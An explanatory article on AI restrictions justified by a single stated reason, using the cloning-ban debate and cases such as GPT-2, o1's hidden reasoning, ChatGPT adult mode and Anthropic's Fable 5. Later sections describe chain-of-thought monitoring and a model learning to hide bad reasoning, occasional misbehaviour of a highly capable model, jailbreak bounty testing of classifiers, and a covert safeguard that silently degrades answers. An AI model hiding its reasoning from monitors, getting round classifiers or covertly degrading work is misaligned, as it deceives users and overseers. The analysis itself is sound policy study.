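# AI restrictions that rest on one stated reason, and what happens when that reason lapses

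## What does it mean for a restriction to rest on one stated reason?

A restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule or decision that withholds an AI model, feature, chip or use from some or all people. For example, a company may hold back a new model or forbid customers from using it in certain ways, a government may bar the export of advanced chips, and a school, office or scientific journal may ban AI tools. Whoever imposes a restriction usually explains it publicly at the time, and the reason they give is its *stated rationale*.

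An AI restriction often has only one stated reason, and that reason may not last. For example, a company that withholds a model because a safeguard is unfinished may later finish the safeguard. A stated reason *lapses* when it stops supporting the restriction, and somebody then has to decide what to do with the restriction. That decision can be hard for outsiders to interpret, because the people who made the restriction may have had other reasons all along. An *unstated concern* is a reason that influenced them but that they never gave publicly. Claiming that one existed requires evidence, such as an internal memo or later testimony. A weak public argument does not show that there was an unstated concern.

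These ideas also apply outside AI. The American debate over human cloning between 1997 and 2002 illustrates them well because several official bodies wrote down which reasons they were relying on and which they were setting aside.

### The ban on human cloning

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. In their method, somatic cell nuclear transfer, researchers replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, prompt the egg to divide, and transfer the resulting embryo to a female's uterus. The offspring is genetically almost identical to the animal that supplied the body cell. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a government advisory panel, what else to do.

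The commission answered in June 1997. Its chapter of conclusions, *Recommendations of the Commission*, called any attempt to create a child this way morally unacceptable and said members had reached consensus because the technique was "not safe to use in humans at this time". It asked Congress for a three-to-five-year ban with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Before the ban expired, an oversight body would report on the state of the science and on the ethical and social issues.

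The commission also had concerns besides safety. The same chapter mentions psychological harm to children who might feel less individual, damage to family life, a form of eugenics, and the temptation to treat people as objects. The commission thought these concerns might justify a ban in the future, but that the country needed more time to discuss them. It therefore stated them but declined to rest the ban on them, which matters later when someone asks whether a reason is new.

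Critics noticed how heavily the commission relied on safety. Pat Mooney, executive director of the campaign group RAFI, now the ETC Group, complained that it had "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues" and reduced a broad moral debate to the safety of mother and embryo. Clinton went further than his commission on the day he received its report. In *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997), he spoke of danger to the child, a threat to "sacred family bonds" and the risk of turning children into objects. His bill nevertheless provided for Congress to revisit the issue in five years, which suits a worry about an immature technique better than a conviction about what families are.

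Congress did not pass a ban in 1998 and still had not passed one by mid-2002. Nearly everyone opposed cloning to produce children, but legislators could not agree on whether to also forbid cloning embryos for medical research. By then President George W. Bush had a new advisory body, the President's Council on Bioethics, studying the subject. *The Ethics of "Reproductive" Cloning* (2002), a staff working paper for the Council's February meeting, criticized the 1997 approach. It argued that people who recoil from cloning mostly object to what a perfected technique would do, so an objection based on safety is not really an objection to cloning and "may in time become a vanishing objection".

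The paper had no official standing, and the Council's own position turned out to be more complicated. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) agreed that deeper concerns were driving a conversation that dwelt, on the surface, on safety, medical benefits and embryo research. But it denied that the safety objection was temporary. More than 90 percent of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in animals had failed to produce a live birth, and the clones that survived had high rates of deformity and disability. Experiments to bring those risks down in humans would themselves be unethical, the Council argued, and so there was no ethical way to find out whether cloning could become safe. To this it added five further concerns:

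- the identity of the cloned child;
- a slide from having children to manufacturing them;
- eugenics;
- confused family relations;
- effects on society at large.

These two criticisms of the safety argument conflict. A ban that rests on safety needs other support before the objection vanishes, unless the objection is permanent, in which case the ban is in less trouble than it looks. The criticisms disagree about whether animal evidence could ever be good enough. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who sat on California's cloning committee, thought it could. In *Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely* (Greely 2002), he told a Senate committee that before anyone seriously considered allowing the procedure, he would want it shown in other mammals, preferably primates, to be as safe or nearly as safe as ordinary reproduction or in vitro fertilization. On that view, the safety reason would lapse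 once such evidence existed, however long that took. The Council's argument is more cautious, but anyone who relies on it alone must keep winning a dispute about biology to keep the ban.

The Council's remark about deeper concerns is about the public debate in general. It might suggest that safety was a *pretext*, meaning a stated reason that was not the real reason for the decision, but it does not show that any member of the 1997 commission privately cared about something else. People who have other reasons can also still mean the one they state. Greely said that the safety concerns were "not a smoke-screen for the other worries". He was speaking for his own side, but he had facts to point to, including birth defects in cloned mammals at ten times the normal rate.

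### One sufficient reason, or several

In 1997, California banned cloning people for five years. It also appointed a committee of twelve to advise on what should follow. According to Greely, every member concluded that the danger to children required a ban. A large majority also concluded that other issues would justify a ban even if the procedure were proven safe.

For that majority, safety was an *independently sufficient* reason, meaning that it would justify the ban on its own, and so was at least one other reason. A restriction supported by two or more independently sufficient reasons is *overdetermined*, and it stays justified if one of them lapses. *Jointly sufficient* reasons justify a restriction only in combination. For example, someone might think that the medical risk would be tolerable for a good enough purpose, and that the strain on families would be tolerable if the procedure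 were safe, but that the two together are too much. The table shows what happens in each case if cloning becomes safe.

| How the reasons stand | The case for a cloning ban | If cloning becomes safe |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | Safety justifies the ban, and no other reason adds support | The ban loses its justification |
| Jointly sufficient reasons | Safety and harm to families justify the ban together; neither would do so alone | The ban loses its justification, though the harm to families is as serious as before |
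| Independently sufficient reasons | Safety would justify the ban alone, and so would harm to families | The ban keeps its justification |

The middle row is the easiest to get wrong because it looks like the bottom row. After the lapse, a defender of the ban can still point to a genuine concern that was there from the start. Whether the case belongs in the bottom row depends on whether people would have imposed the restriction for that concern alone, which they seldom write down at the time. The 1997 commission came close but hedged, saying that the physical risk to the child "might be sufficient" to justify a prohibition.

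Members of a group can agree on a restriction without agreeing on the reasons for it. Greely reported that the Californian majority did not agree on which of the other issues was compelling. Suppose that nine of the twelve members each had a second sufficient reason, and that three chose the child's identity, three chose family life and three chose eugenics. (These numbers are invented; the testimony gives none.) If cloning became safe, the ban would still have nine votes, but the committee could not give a reason for it that more than three members shared. Similarly, all seventeen members of the President's Council who recorded a view favored a permanent ban "for some or all of these reasons", but they gave the reasons different weights.

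An institution may also be able to act on only one reason, whatever its staff think. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over human cloning under the laws that govern drugs and similar products. In BioCentury's *Congress considering cloning legislation*, Representative Billy Tauzin objected that this authority covered safety but not ethics, so it was unclear whether the agency would permit cloning once it considered the procedure safe. California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable*, citing a *Washington Post* report, said the agency would be "obliged" to permit the research once safety was proved. The agency and the California committee could therefore have supported the same prohibition, even though the agency belongs in the top row of the table and most of the committee in the bottom row.

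### How a reason lapses, and what can follow

A stated reason can lapse because it was false. If the deformities in cloned animals had come from a fault in laboratory procedure unrelated to cloning, the commission would have been wrong about the danger from the start. A reason can also lapse because someone fixed a real problem. A result that met Greely's test in primates would be strong evidence that better technique had removed the danger.

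A reason may also lapse when the same thing becomes available elsewhere and withholding it no longer keeps it from anyone. Whether it does depends on what the reason was. Availability abroad weakens the case for a ban meant to keep a technique out of the world. It does much less to weaken the case for a ban meant to protect the children born through the technique, since a clinic in another country does not make the procedure any safer at home. The 1997 cloning ban was meant to protect children, so its reason would still have held if clones had been born abroad. Many restrictions on technology are meant to keep it out of the world, or serve both purposes.

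A restriction that rests on one stated reason can be lifted once that reason no longer holds. A sunset clause makes lifting the default, because the law expires unless someone acts to keep it. In a table of state laws on the Guttmacher Institute's site, Sonfield lists cloning bans in California, Louisiana and Rhode Island that were due to expire in 2003, and permanent bans in Michigan and Virginia.

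The restriction can also be *narrowed* to cover fewer people or uses. The 1997 commission outlined a version of this in which, if a ban ever ended, research trials with independent review and informed consent should come before any clinical use. *Cloning Californians?* (Quintero, 2002) recounts that California's committee considered allowing some cloning under regulation but found numerous practical difficulties with the idea.

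A third possibility is that the authorities keep the restriction but justify it with a *replacement rationale*, a reason they first give publicly after the original one has weakened. The moral concerns about cloning would not fit this description neatly. If Congress had banned cloning for safety in 1997, then renewed the ban for the sake of family life after the technique improved, it would have been relying on family life for the first time, but that reason would have been on record for years. The record would make it somewhat harder to argue that someone invented the reason to save the ban.

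Finally, the authorities can keep the restriction for *no reason*, usually because repeal takes effort and nobody makes it. Permanent bans carry this risk in a way that temporary ones do not. California's committee knowingly accepted it when it recommended a ban with no expiry date and said, in a passage that Quintero quotes, that "the burden of going forward" should fall on those who wanted a change. California Healthline's *Davis Signs Legislation To Bolster Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Therapeutic Cloning* reports that Governor Gray Davis then signed a bill in September 2002 to make the moratorium permanent, a little over three months before it would have expired. The original reason had not lapsed, since cloning was no safer than the committee had said it was, but the new law removed the date on which legislators would have had to reconsider their reasons.

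A lapse does not by itself show whether the restriction was right. If cloning became safe tomorrow, the 1997 commission would still have been correct about the risk to a child in 1997. Even a reason that proves false may have been the best reading of the evidence at the time. The ban might also remain justified on other grounds, as most of the California committee believed. And a restriction can be wrong even if its stated reason is true, for instance if the danger was real but too small to outweigh a couple's freedom to have children. The lapse shows only that the stated reason no longer supports the restriction, and somebody still has to examine the others.

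### Safety cases argue in the opposite direction

Much of the technical writing on how to justify decisions about AI concerns a different kind of argument, the *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

Safety cases came to AI from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and note that the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. They also stress that engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service. A safety case may contain separate lines of argument (*argument legs*) and recorded doubts that would weaken them if true (*defeaters*).

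A safety case is an argument for permitting something, such as the release of an AI system, so if it fails, the cautious choice is to hold the system back. Losing the only reason for a restriction has the opposite effect, because it removes the case for holding the system back, and would-be users can fairly ask why they still cannot have it.

The two arguments address the same point when the stated reason for a restriction is that nobody has yet shown the thing to be safe. The commission's reason in 1997 was close to this. A successful safety case removes that reason, but it does not remove other kinds of reason. Evidence that cloned children would be healthy has no bearing on whether it is right to choose a child's entire genetic makeup in advance. The argument for withholding also lacks a format as settled as the safety case. Feakins and colleagues discuss one candidate, the "risk case",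 which reviewers would read alongside the safety case, as an influential paper on AI proposed. Industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, had already considered and rejected risk cases for other technologies, so it remains an open question how a record could set out several reasons for one restriction.

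## Why would an institution with several concerns state only one?

An institution with several concerns may state only one for ordinary reasons, the most obvious of which is legal. An agency may act only for purposes that its statute allows, so its lawyers tend to leave other purposes out of the public explanation, because including them would mostly help people who want to challenge the rule in court. The FDA was in this position with cloning, according to critics who said its authority covered safety but not ethics. US export controls also rest on statutory grounds, chiefly national security and foreign policy. A private company is much freer to choose its reasons, so legal authority explains little about why a company gives only one.

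Disagreement within a group can also lead it to state only one concern. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained that people who disagree about principles still settle legal cases by agreeing on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. They offer nothing more abstract than the case requires, and if they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thinks this promotes stability and lets people with different values show each other respect. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that it happens well beyond the courts, including in democratic debate.

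An institution could state only one reason because its members agree on only one. Members of the California cloning committee agreed on the danger to children but not on any further objection. If a committee like that had to sign one justification, it would choose safety, and the other reasons would go unstated even if nobody was trying to hide them.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended that AI policy researchers agree on shared policies without first settling why they support them. Some of these researchers focus on present-day harms and others on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. For example, those worried about crime or misinformation and those worried about advanced AI eventually becoming available to anyone could all support caution in publishing research that people could misuse. Stix and Maas acknowledged that it may then be unclear what the agreement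 depends on or when one side will abandon it. A restriction made this way can seem to have only one reason. When that reason lapses, some supporters may think the job is done, while others who never cared much about that reason may still want the restriction.

Officials also like reasons they can measure. The economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was puzzled that they were so often needlessly expensive. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he concluded that regulators were trying to minimize their own costs, including the costs of mistakes and enforcement. Simple, uniform rules keep both low. For instance, regulators required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for less money.

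Yandle was writing about rules, but much the same applies to reasons. If a company withholds a model because it scored too high on a test of hacking ability, its staff have something to check and its customers get a definite answer, which a worry that the model will make people lonelier doesn't provide. But a measurable reason is also the easiest to see lapse, so once the company has a safeguard that blocks the hacking, everyone can ask for the model.

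Yandle's title refers to a less innocent cause. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they gain customers when the legal sellers close. Only the Baptists' argument can be made in public. Similarly, a leading AI company might support safety rules partly because they burden smaller rivals, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, has described AI regulation as a "Baptists and bootleggers" problem. A 2018 working paper, also called *Bootleggers & Baptists*, adds that the public-spirited arguments that win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. If so, a business that benefits from a restriction has an incentive to change its public argument when the administration changes, and outsiders would see one stated reason replace another.

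Giving both kinds of reason may also backfire. The consultancy Influence at Work describes an experiment in which people read a donation request that gave two self-interested reasons, two altruistic reasons, or all four. Those who saw all four were much less willing to give, apparently because they recognized an attempt to influence them. A company with a safety reason and a commercial one might decide to mention only safety.

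### Can an extra reason weaken a case?

A speculative reason might similarly reduce an institution's credibility. If a company says it is withholding a model because criminals could use it for fraud, then adds that the model may be capable of suffering, some listeners will take the whole statement less seriously. Psychologists have tested several versions of this idea, with mixed results.

The oldest of these is the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant information makes people's predictions less extreme. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley told people that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability* that people made strong predictions from the hours alone but moderated them, sometimes dramatically, after learning something useless, such as how many plants he kept. Tetlock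 and Boettger ran their own version with 160 undergraduates, ten to a condition, and led some of them to expect to have to justify their answers. Those students diluted their predictions more. They also responded more strongly to relevant extra information, which makes the effect hard to apply here because an institution's second reason is usually relevant.

The original finding has not held up well. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the grades experiment in a preregistered study of 796 people and found no dilution. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, had already attributed the 1981 result to details that made the student a worse fit for the stereotype of a lazy or diligent person. They argued that more typical details could remove or reverse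 the effect. But *The dilution effect* reports dilution in experiments on witness testimony, where it was stronger when the irrelevant information came from an unreliable source, and *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports it in judgments of moral character.

Experiments on reasons that are relevant but weak come closer to an institution's problem. In *"Top 10" reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) gave 34 smokers either a US government list of ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest reasons from it. On a seven-point scale, their inclination to quit averaged 5.36 after two reasons and 3.90 after ten. In another study, 107 students rated their likelihood of voting at 6.25 after reading three reasons to vote and 5.54 after reading ten. A third study, of 54 students who wanted to be fit, found that the short list worked better only among those who enjoy thinking hard. The samples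 were small, and all three studies measured what people said they would do.

In one experiment by Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson (2014), people read a shampoo advertisement with between one and six claims. According to the business site SmartCompany, people's impressions improved up to the third claim and declined from the fourth. The decline disappeared when people had to memorize a seven-digit number at the same time, presumably because suspicion takes some attention. Carlson's explanation, in CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, is that a persuader who makes four or more claims seems to be trying too hard. He says the pattern does not hold when the audience thinks the source has no motive to persuade. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) replicates the result, but only among people who were not forming mental images as they read.

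At most, these experiments give an institution grounds to leave out a weak reason, not to state just one concern. Three claims about shampoo did better than one, and the short lists about smoking and voting kept the strongest reasons. The experiments also cast doubt on whether institutions leave reasons out to persuade people. When Weaver and colleagues asked another 34 people which smoking campaign they would choose if their job were to persuade smokers, 88 percent picked the list of ten. Officials who share that instinct will tend to give too many reasons.

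### The true-rejection test

People often told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, that they dismissed his ideas because he had no PhD. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), he doubted that a degree would have helped. He thought most of these people had rejected the ideas instantly, because they sounded like science fiction or a cult, and had looked for a justification afterwards. By the "true reason" he meant whatever made them reject the ideas at that moment, which may not be the best argument available. He gave the example of Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, who spent six years writing up the technical details and got the PhD that critics had asked for. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the critics did not change their minds.

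The essay implies a test, which is to ask whether you would change your mind if the stated reason went away. A company that withholds a model because a safeguard is unfinished can ask whether it would release the model as soon as the safeguard worked. If it would not, it has another reason, and it would do better to say so before the safeguard is ready.

A "no" does not make the stated reason false, though. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that many factors can combine to produce a judgment, and another replied that more than one factor may be decisive alone. Most of the California committee would have failed the test, since they would have kept the ban even if cloning became safe, but all of them considered the danger to children a sufficient reason for it. The opposite error occurs when two reasons are sufficient only together. Removing either one changes the decision, so an institution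 that asks only about its stated reason will pass the test while leaving another necessary concern unmentioned.

### How could an outsider show that an unstated concern existed?

Suppose a company withholds a voice-cloning feature and says it cannot yet detect fraud. An outsider suspects the company also feared lawsuits from actors.

The best evidence would be a memo about the lawsuits, written before the decision and addressed to the people who made it, because its author could not have been trying to defend an explanation that had already failed. Even that would not be conclusive, because large companies produce memos about all kinds of risks, and the executives may have read this one and dismissed it. A former executive could testify about whether they did, but former executives forget things, and some have a grievance or a reputation to protect. Sincere testimony can also be wrong. In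 a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot correctly report what influenced their own responses.

An outsider can still compare the restriction with its stated reason. If the company blocks clones of famous actors but lets customers clone anyone else, preventing fraud is a strange explanation, since a fraudster would be more likely to imitate a victim's relative. Yudkowsky used this kind of evidence when he pointed out that nobody demanded a PhD from him for writing about human rationality. But a rule can also fit its reason badly for administrative reasons. If the company blocked all voice cloning, including by patients who were about to lose their own voices, it might only have wanted a rule that was easy to enforce.

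What the company does after its stated reason lapses is also evidence of its motives. If it builds a reliable fraud detector and promptly releases the feature, fraud was probably what had held it back. If it still withholds the feature, an outsider learns less, because the company may have feared lawsuits all along, started to fear them only recently, or not yet updated its policy.

Courts can compel documents and testimony, and they sometimes find that a stated reason was a pretext. Journalists and researchers usually have to rely on how poorly the stated reason fits the restriction and on what the company does later. That evidence is enough to justify asking the company about lawsuits, but rarely enough to say that lawsuits were the reason. Yudkowsky also recommends asking, and warns that psychoanalyzing an opponent in public tends to wreck the conversation.

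A skeptic would say that the stated reason is often the whole reason. A group that has found a sufficient reason has little cause to look for more. Its members will have other worries, but a worry that did not affect the decision is not an unstated concern. Hidden motives are also easy to allege. Almost every restriction benefits somebody, so a critic can nearly always find a bootlegger, and the company's denial will not help because a guilty company would deny it too. Weaver's finding about the list of ten slightly supports the skeptic, since it suggests that people who have a second reason usually want to mention it.

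The skeptic seems right to start with the reason the institution gave. The argument is weaker when admitting another reason would have hurt the institution. An agency whose statute excludes a concern, or a company that would be embarrassed by one, will probably not mention it even when the concern is real. Its silence is therefore poor evidence that it has no such concern, though it isn't evidence of one either.

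### OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning

Companies do sometimes admit to an awkward reason. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025) reports that users at launch saw only a summary of this reasoning, and that developers did not get even the summary, though they paid for all of the reasoning. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes OpenAI as citing "multiple factors including user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue" monitoring of the reasoning.

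Competitive advantage is the sort of reason that Yandle's bootleggers would leave out. Willison, a software developer, took OpenAI's mention of it to mean that the company did not want rivals to train their models on its work. He was unhappy with the policy, but because OpenAI had acknowledged a commercial motive, he could argue with the company about that motive without first proving it existed.

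Monitoring is a less obvious reason to hide the reasoning, since a company can monitor text that it also publishes. OpenAI wanted to read the model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. If it trained the model to keep that reasoning presentable, the model might learn to leave out its bad thoughts, and the reasoning would be of little use for monitoring. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the reasoning unmoderated, but it did not want users to see what the model might then write. Hiding the reasoning was justified only by both concerns together, because OpenAI could have cleaned up the reasoning and shown it if it had no plan to monitor, or shown everything if it had no worry about what users saw.

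Competitive advantage might have been enough by itself, but OpenAI did not say whether it was. So although the company disclosed several reasons, an outsider could not tell what it would do if one lapsed. For example, if rivals learned to build equally good reasoning models without OpenAI's text, the commercial reason would weaken but the case for monitoring would be unaffected. OpenAI was still making that case in December 2025, when its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

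## What happened when AI companies' reasons for withholding models or features weakened?

OpenAI was fairly open about why it hid o1's reasoning. It had been publicly explaining such decisions since 2019, when it withheld the language model GPT-2.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and found that it could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

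Larger versions followed over the next few months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, call this a staged release and explain that the gaps between versions gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI released a version about half the size of the full model and said it planned to release the full model too, unless its research partners found something worrying or people misused the version already out. This shifted the burden of proof, because in February the possibility of misuse had been enough to hold the model back.

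In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is weak evidence of safety, because people who use a model to write spam don't usually report it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Its earlier fear of misuse had some basis. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's partners had confirmed that GPT-2's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect.

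Other developers were also catching up. By August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full GPT-2 model, although some of them also chose a staged release, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan despite the larger models to give other researchers a test case of a complete staged release, although it could have argued that withholding GPT-2 no longer stopped anyone from getting a comparable model.

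So the restriction was also meant as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but doubted it needed so much fanfare. His institute had used a staged release for its model Grover.

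OpenAI's wish to use the GPT-2 release as practice does not make its worry about misuse a pretext, and it had called the release an experiment from the first day. But the value of that practice did not depend on evidence about misuse. If OpenAI had learned in April that GPT-2 was harmless, it would still have had some reason to finish the experiment, though that reason alone probably would not have justified withholding the model in the first place.

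### Adult content in ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive to be "careful with mental health issues". He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the limits in most cases. From December, adults who verified their age would be able to generate erotica. Many people objected, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that Altman defiantly defended the decision.

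Mental health concerns cannot fully explain OpenAI's limits on erotica, although Altman implied in his post that they were the obstacle and that OpenAI had removed it. TechSpot notes that OpenAI had avoided x-rated material since ChatGPT launched. Concern for vulnerable users may explain why the chatbot became so strict, but probably not why OpenAI excluded erotica in the first place. The promise to check ages also implies a separate reason, protecting minors.

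OpenAI did not release the adult mode in December. The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout* reports that Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that month, telling them to focus on the core ChatGPT product through the first quarter of 2026. In March OpenAI postponed the mode again. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reports that the company said it had higher-priority upgrades to work on and that "getting the experience right will take more time". OpenAI added that it still believed in treating adults like adults.

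Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI had also just shut down its video app Sora and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the indefinite hold. It said it was refocusing on other products, which TechSpot notes was also its explanation for closing Sora. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company also wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product.

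A shortage of staff explains why nobody finished the erotica feature, but it isn't an objection to erotica, and it stops mattering once engineers are free. The research explanation is a reason for the restriction itself and could last much longer. OpenAI did not say what result it would accept, and a study of emotional attachment might take years or produce unfavorable results.

It is debatable whether the research explanation is a replacement rationale. OpenAI first gave it publicly after the mental-health reason had supposedly lapsed, which fits the definition. But emotional attachment to a chatbot is arguably a mental-health issue too. Altman may have been right that OpenAI had dealt with the most serious cases, such as users in crisis, but wrong to assume that this also made erotica safe. On that reading, the original reason never fully lapsed, and OpenAI still wanted to know more about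 the problem five months after announcing that it had fixed it.

The reported pushback suggests that other concerns also mattered, but doesn't show which ones. Investors could have objected because they feared harm to users, damage to the company's reputation or a waste of money, and only harm to users matches what OpenAI said it wanted to research. An outsider can fairly say that people around the company opposed the feature, but would be guessing to say that OpenAI invented the research question to give those people a respectable way out.

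### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models. In tests it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In the model's *System Card*, published in April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release the model generally, "largely due to these capabilities." Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organizations that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

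In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic also said it hoped eventually to let users deploy models of this class at scale, but first needed "cybersecurity (and other) safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". Willison often criticizes AI companies' restrictions, but he thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

The word "largely" leaves room for other reasons, and misalignment, which the system card discusses, may be one. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning roughly that it behaved as its developers intended more reliably than earlier models. But on the rare occasions when it misbehaved, its skill made the results "very concerning". Anthropic had been worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. It judged the overall risk from misalignment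 very low, though higher than for previous models. Anthropic did not say whether this concern influenced its decision about release, and none of this shows that it did.

Anthropic also said that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model, so no rule written beforehand specified how good the safeguards had to be. The company set the condition when it announced the restriction and also decided when it had met the condition.

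Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly this happened. On June 9 the company launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 runs with a full set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

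Anthropic said the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" and gave some evidence. It had offered outsiders a bounty for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards in general rather than for a single request, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. One external partner tried harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. Anthropic conceded that preventing every such jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

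Anthropic said it had met its original condition for most uses, and it narrowed the restriction to match. Hacking with a model this capable was as dangerous in June as in April, and Anthropic still allowed only selected defenders to use the full cyber capabilities. Everyone else could use the rest of the model. Anthropic estimated that the classifiers would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

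Rivals do not seem to have made the restriction pointless. Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Anthropic had a commercial incentive to say so, but the claim counts against the view that it released Fable 5 because attackers could already get the same capabilities elsewhere. There may still have been commercial pressure. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. This gave Anthropic a motive to hurry, but it is not evidence that the company lowered its standard.

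When Anthropic narrowed the restriction, it also added reasons that had played little part in April. Fable 5 passes most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model. In April Anthropic had judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of a catastrophe from novel biological or chemical weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. By June it was "no longer certain" that blocking a short list of weapons-related questions was enough. It cited concern about well-resourced attackers and a test in which its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The models did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This looks like a new reason based on new evidence.

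The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic said this could spread dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. Blocking distillation also keeps others from copying Anthropic's main product without paying, a benefit the company had less reason to emphasize.

The arrangement lasted, apart from an interruption in June, when a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models. In September Anthropic released another pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with stronger cyber capabilities overall than any model it had released before. Once the company relied on classifiers, it no longer had to withhold a whole model when only some of its capabilities were dangerous, but every later release depended on the classifiers keeping up.

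### The dispute over building competing AI

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, which Anthropic described only in the system card. It covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing the chips they run on. In the passage, which Willison reproduces, Anthropic first gave a safety reason, "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", and then added that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service. Anthropic said that enforcing the ban technically avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

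Unlike the other safeguards, this one was hidden from users. Those who triggered it would get a deliberately weaker answer from Fable 5, with no notice and no switch to the older model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's list of methods, which included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

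The reaction was furious, though the critics Goldman quotes made different complaints. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was appalled that Anthropic would degrade the tools he used for his work in an underhand way, and called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

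Howard's objection is the most useful for working out the restriction's purpose. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI development, then Anthropic's own researchers are a fairly large source of that danger, yet the rule did not apply to them. A ban only on outsiders fits a wish to hold back competitors much better than it fits a concern about that danger.

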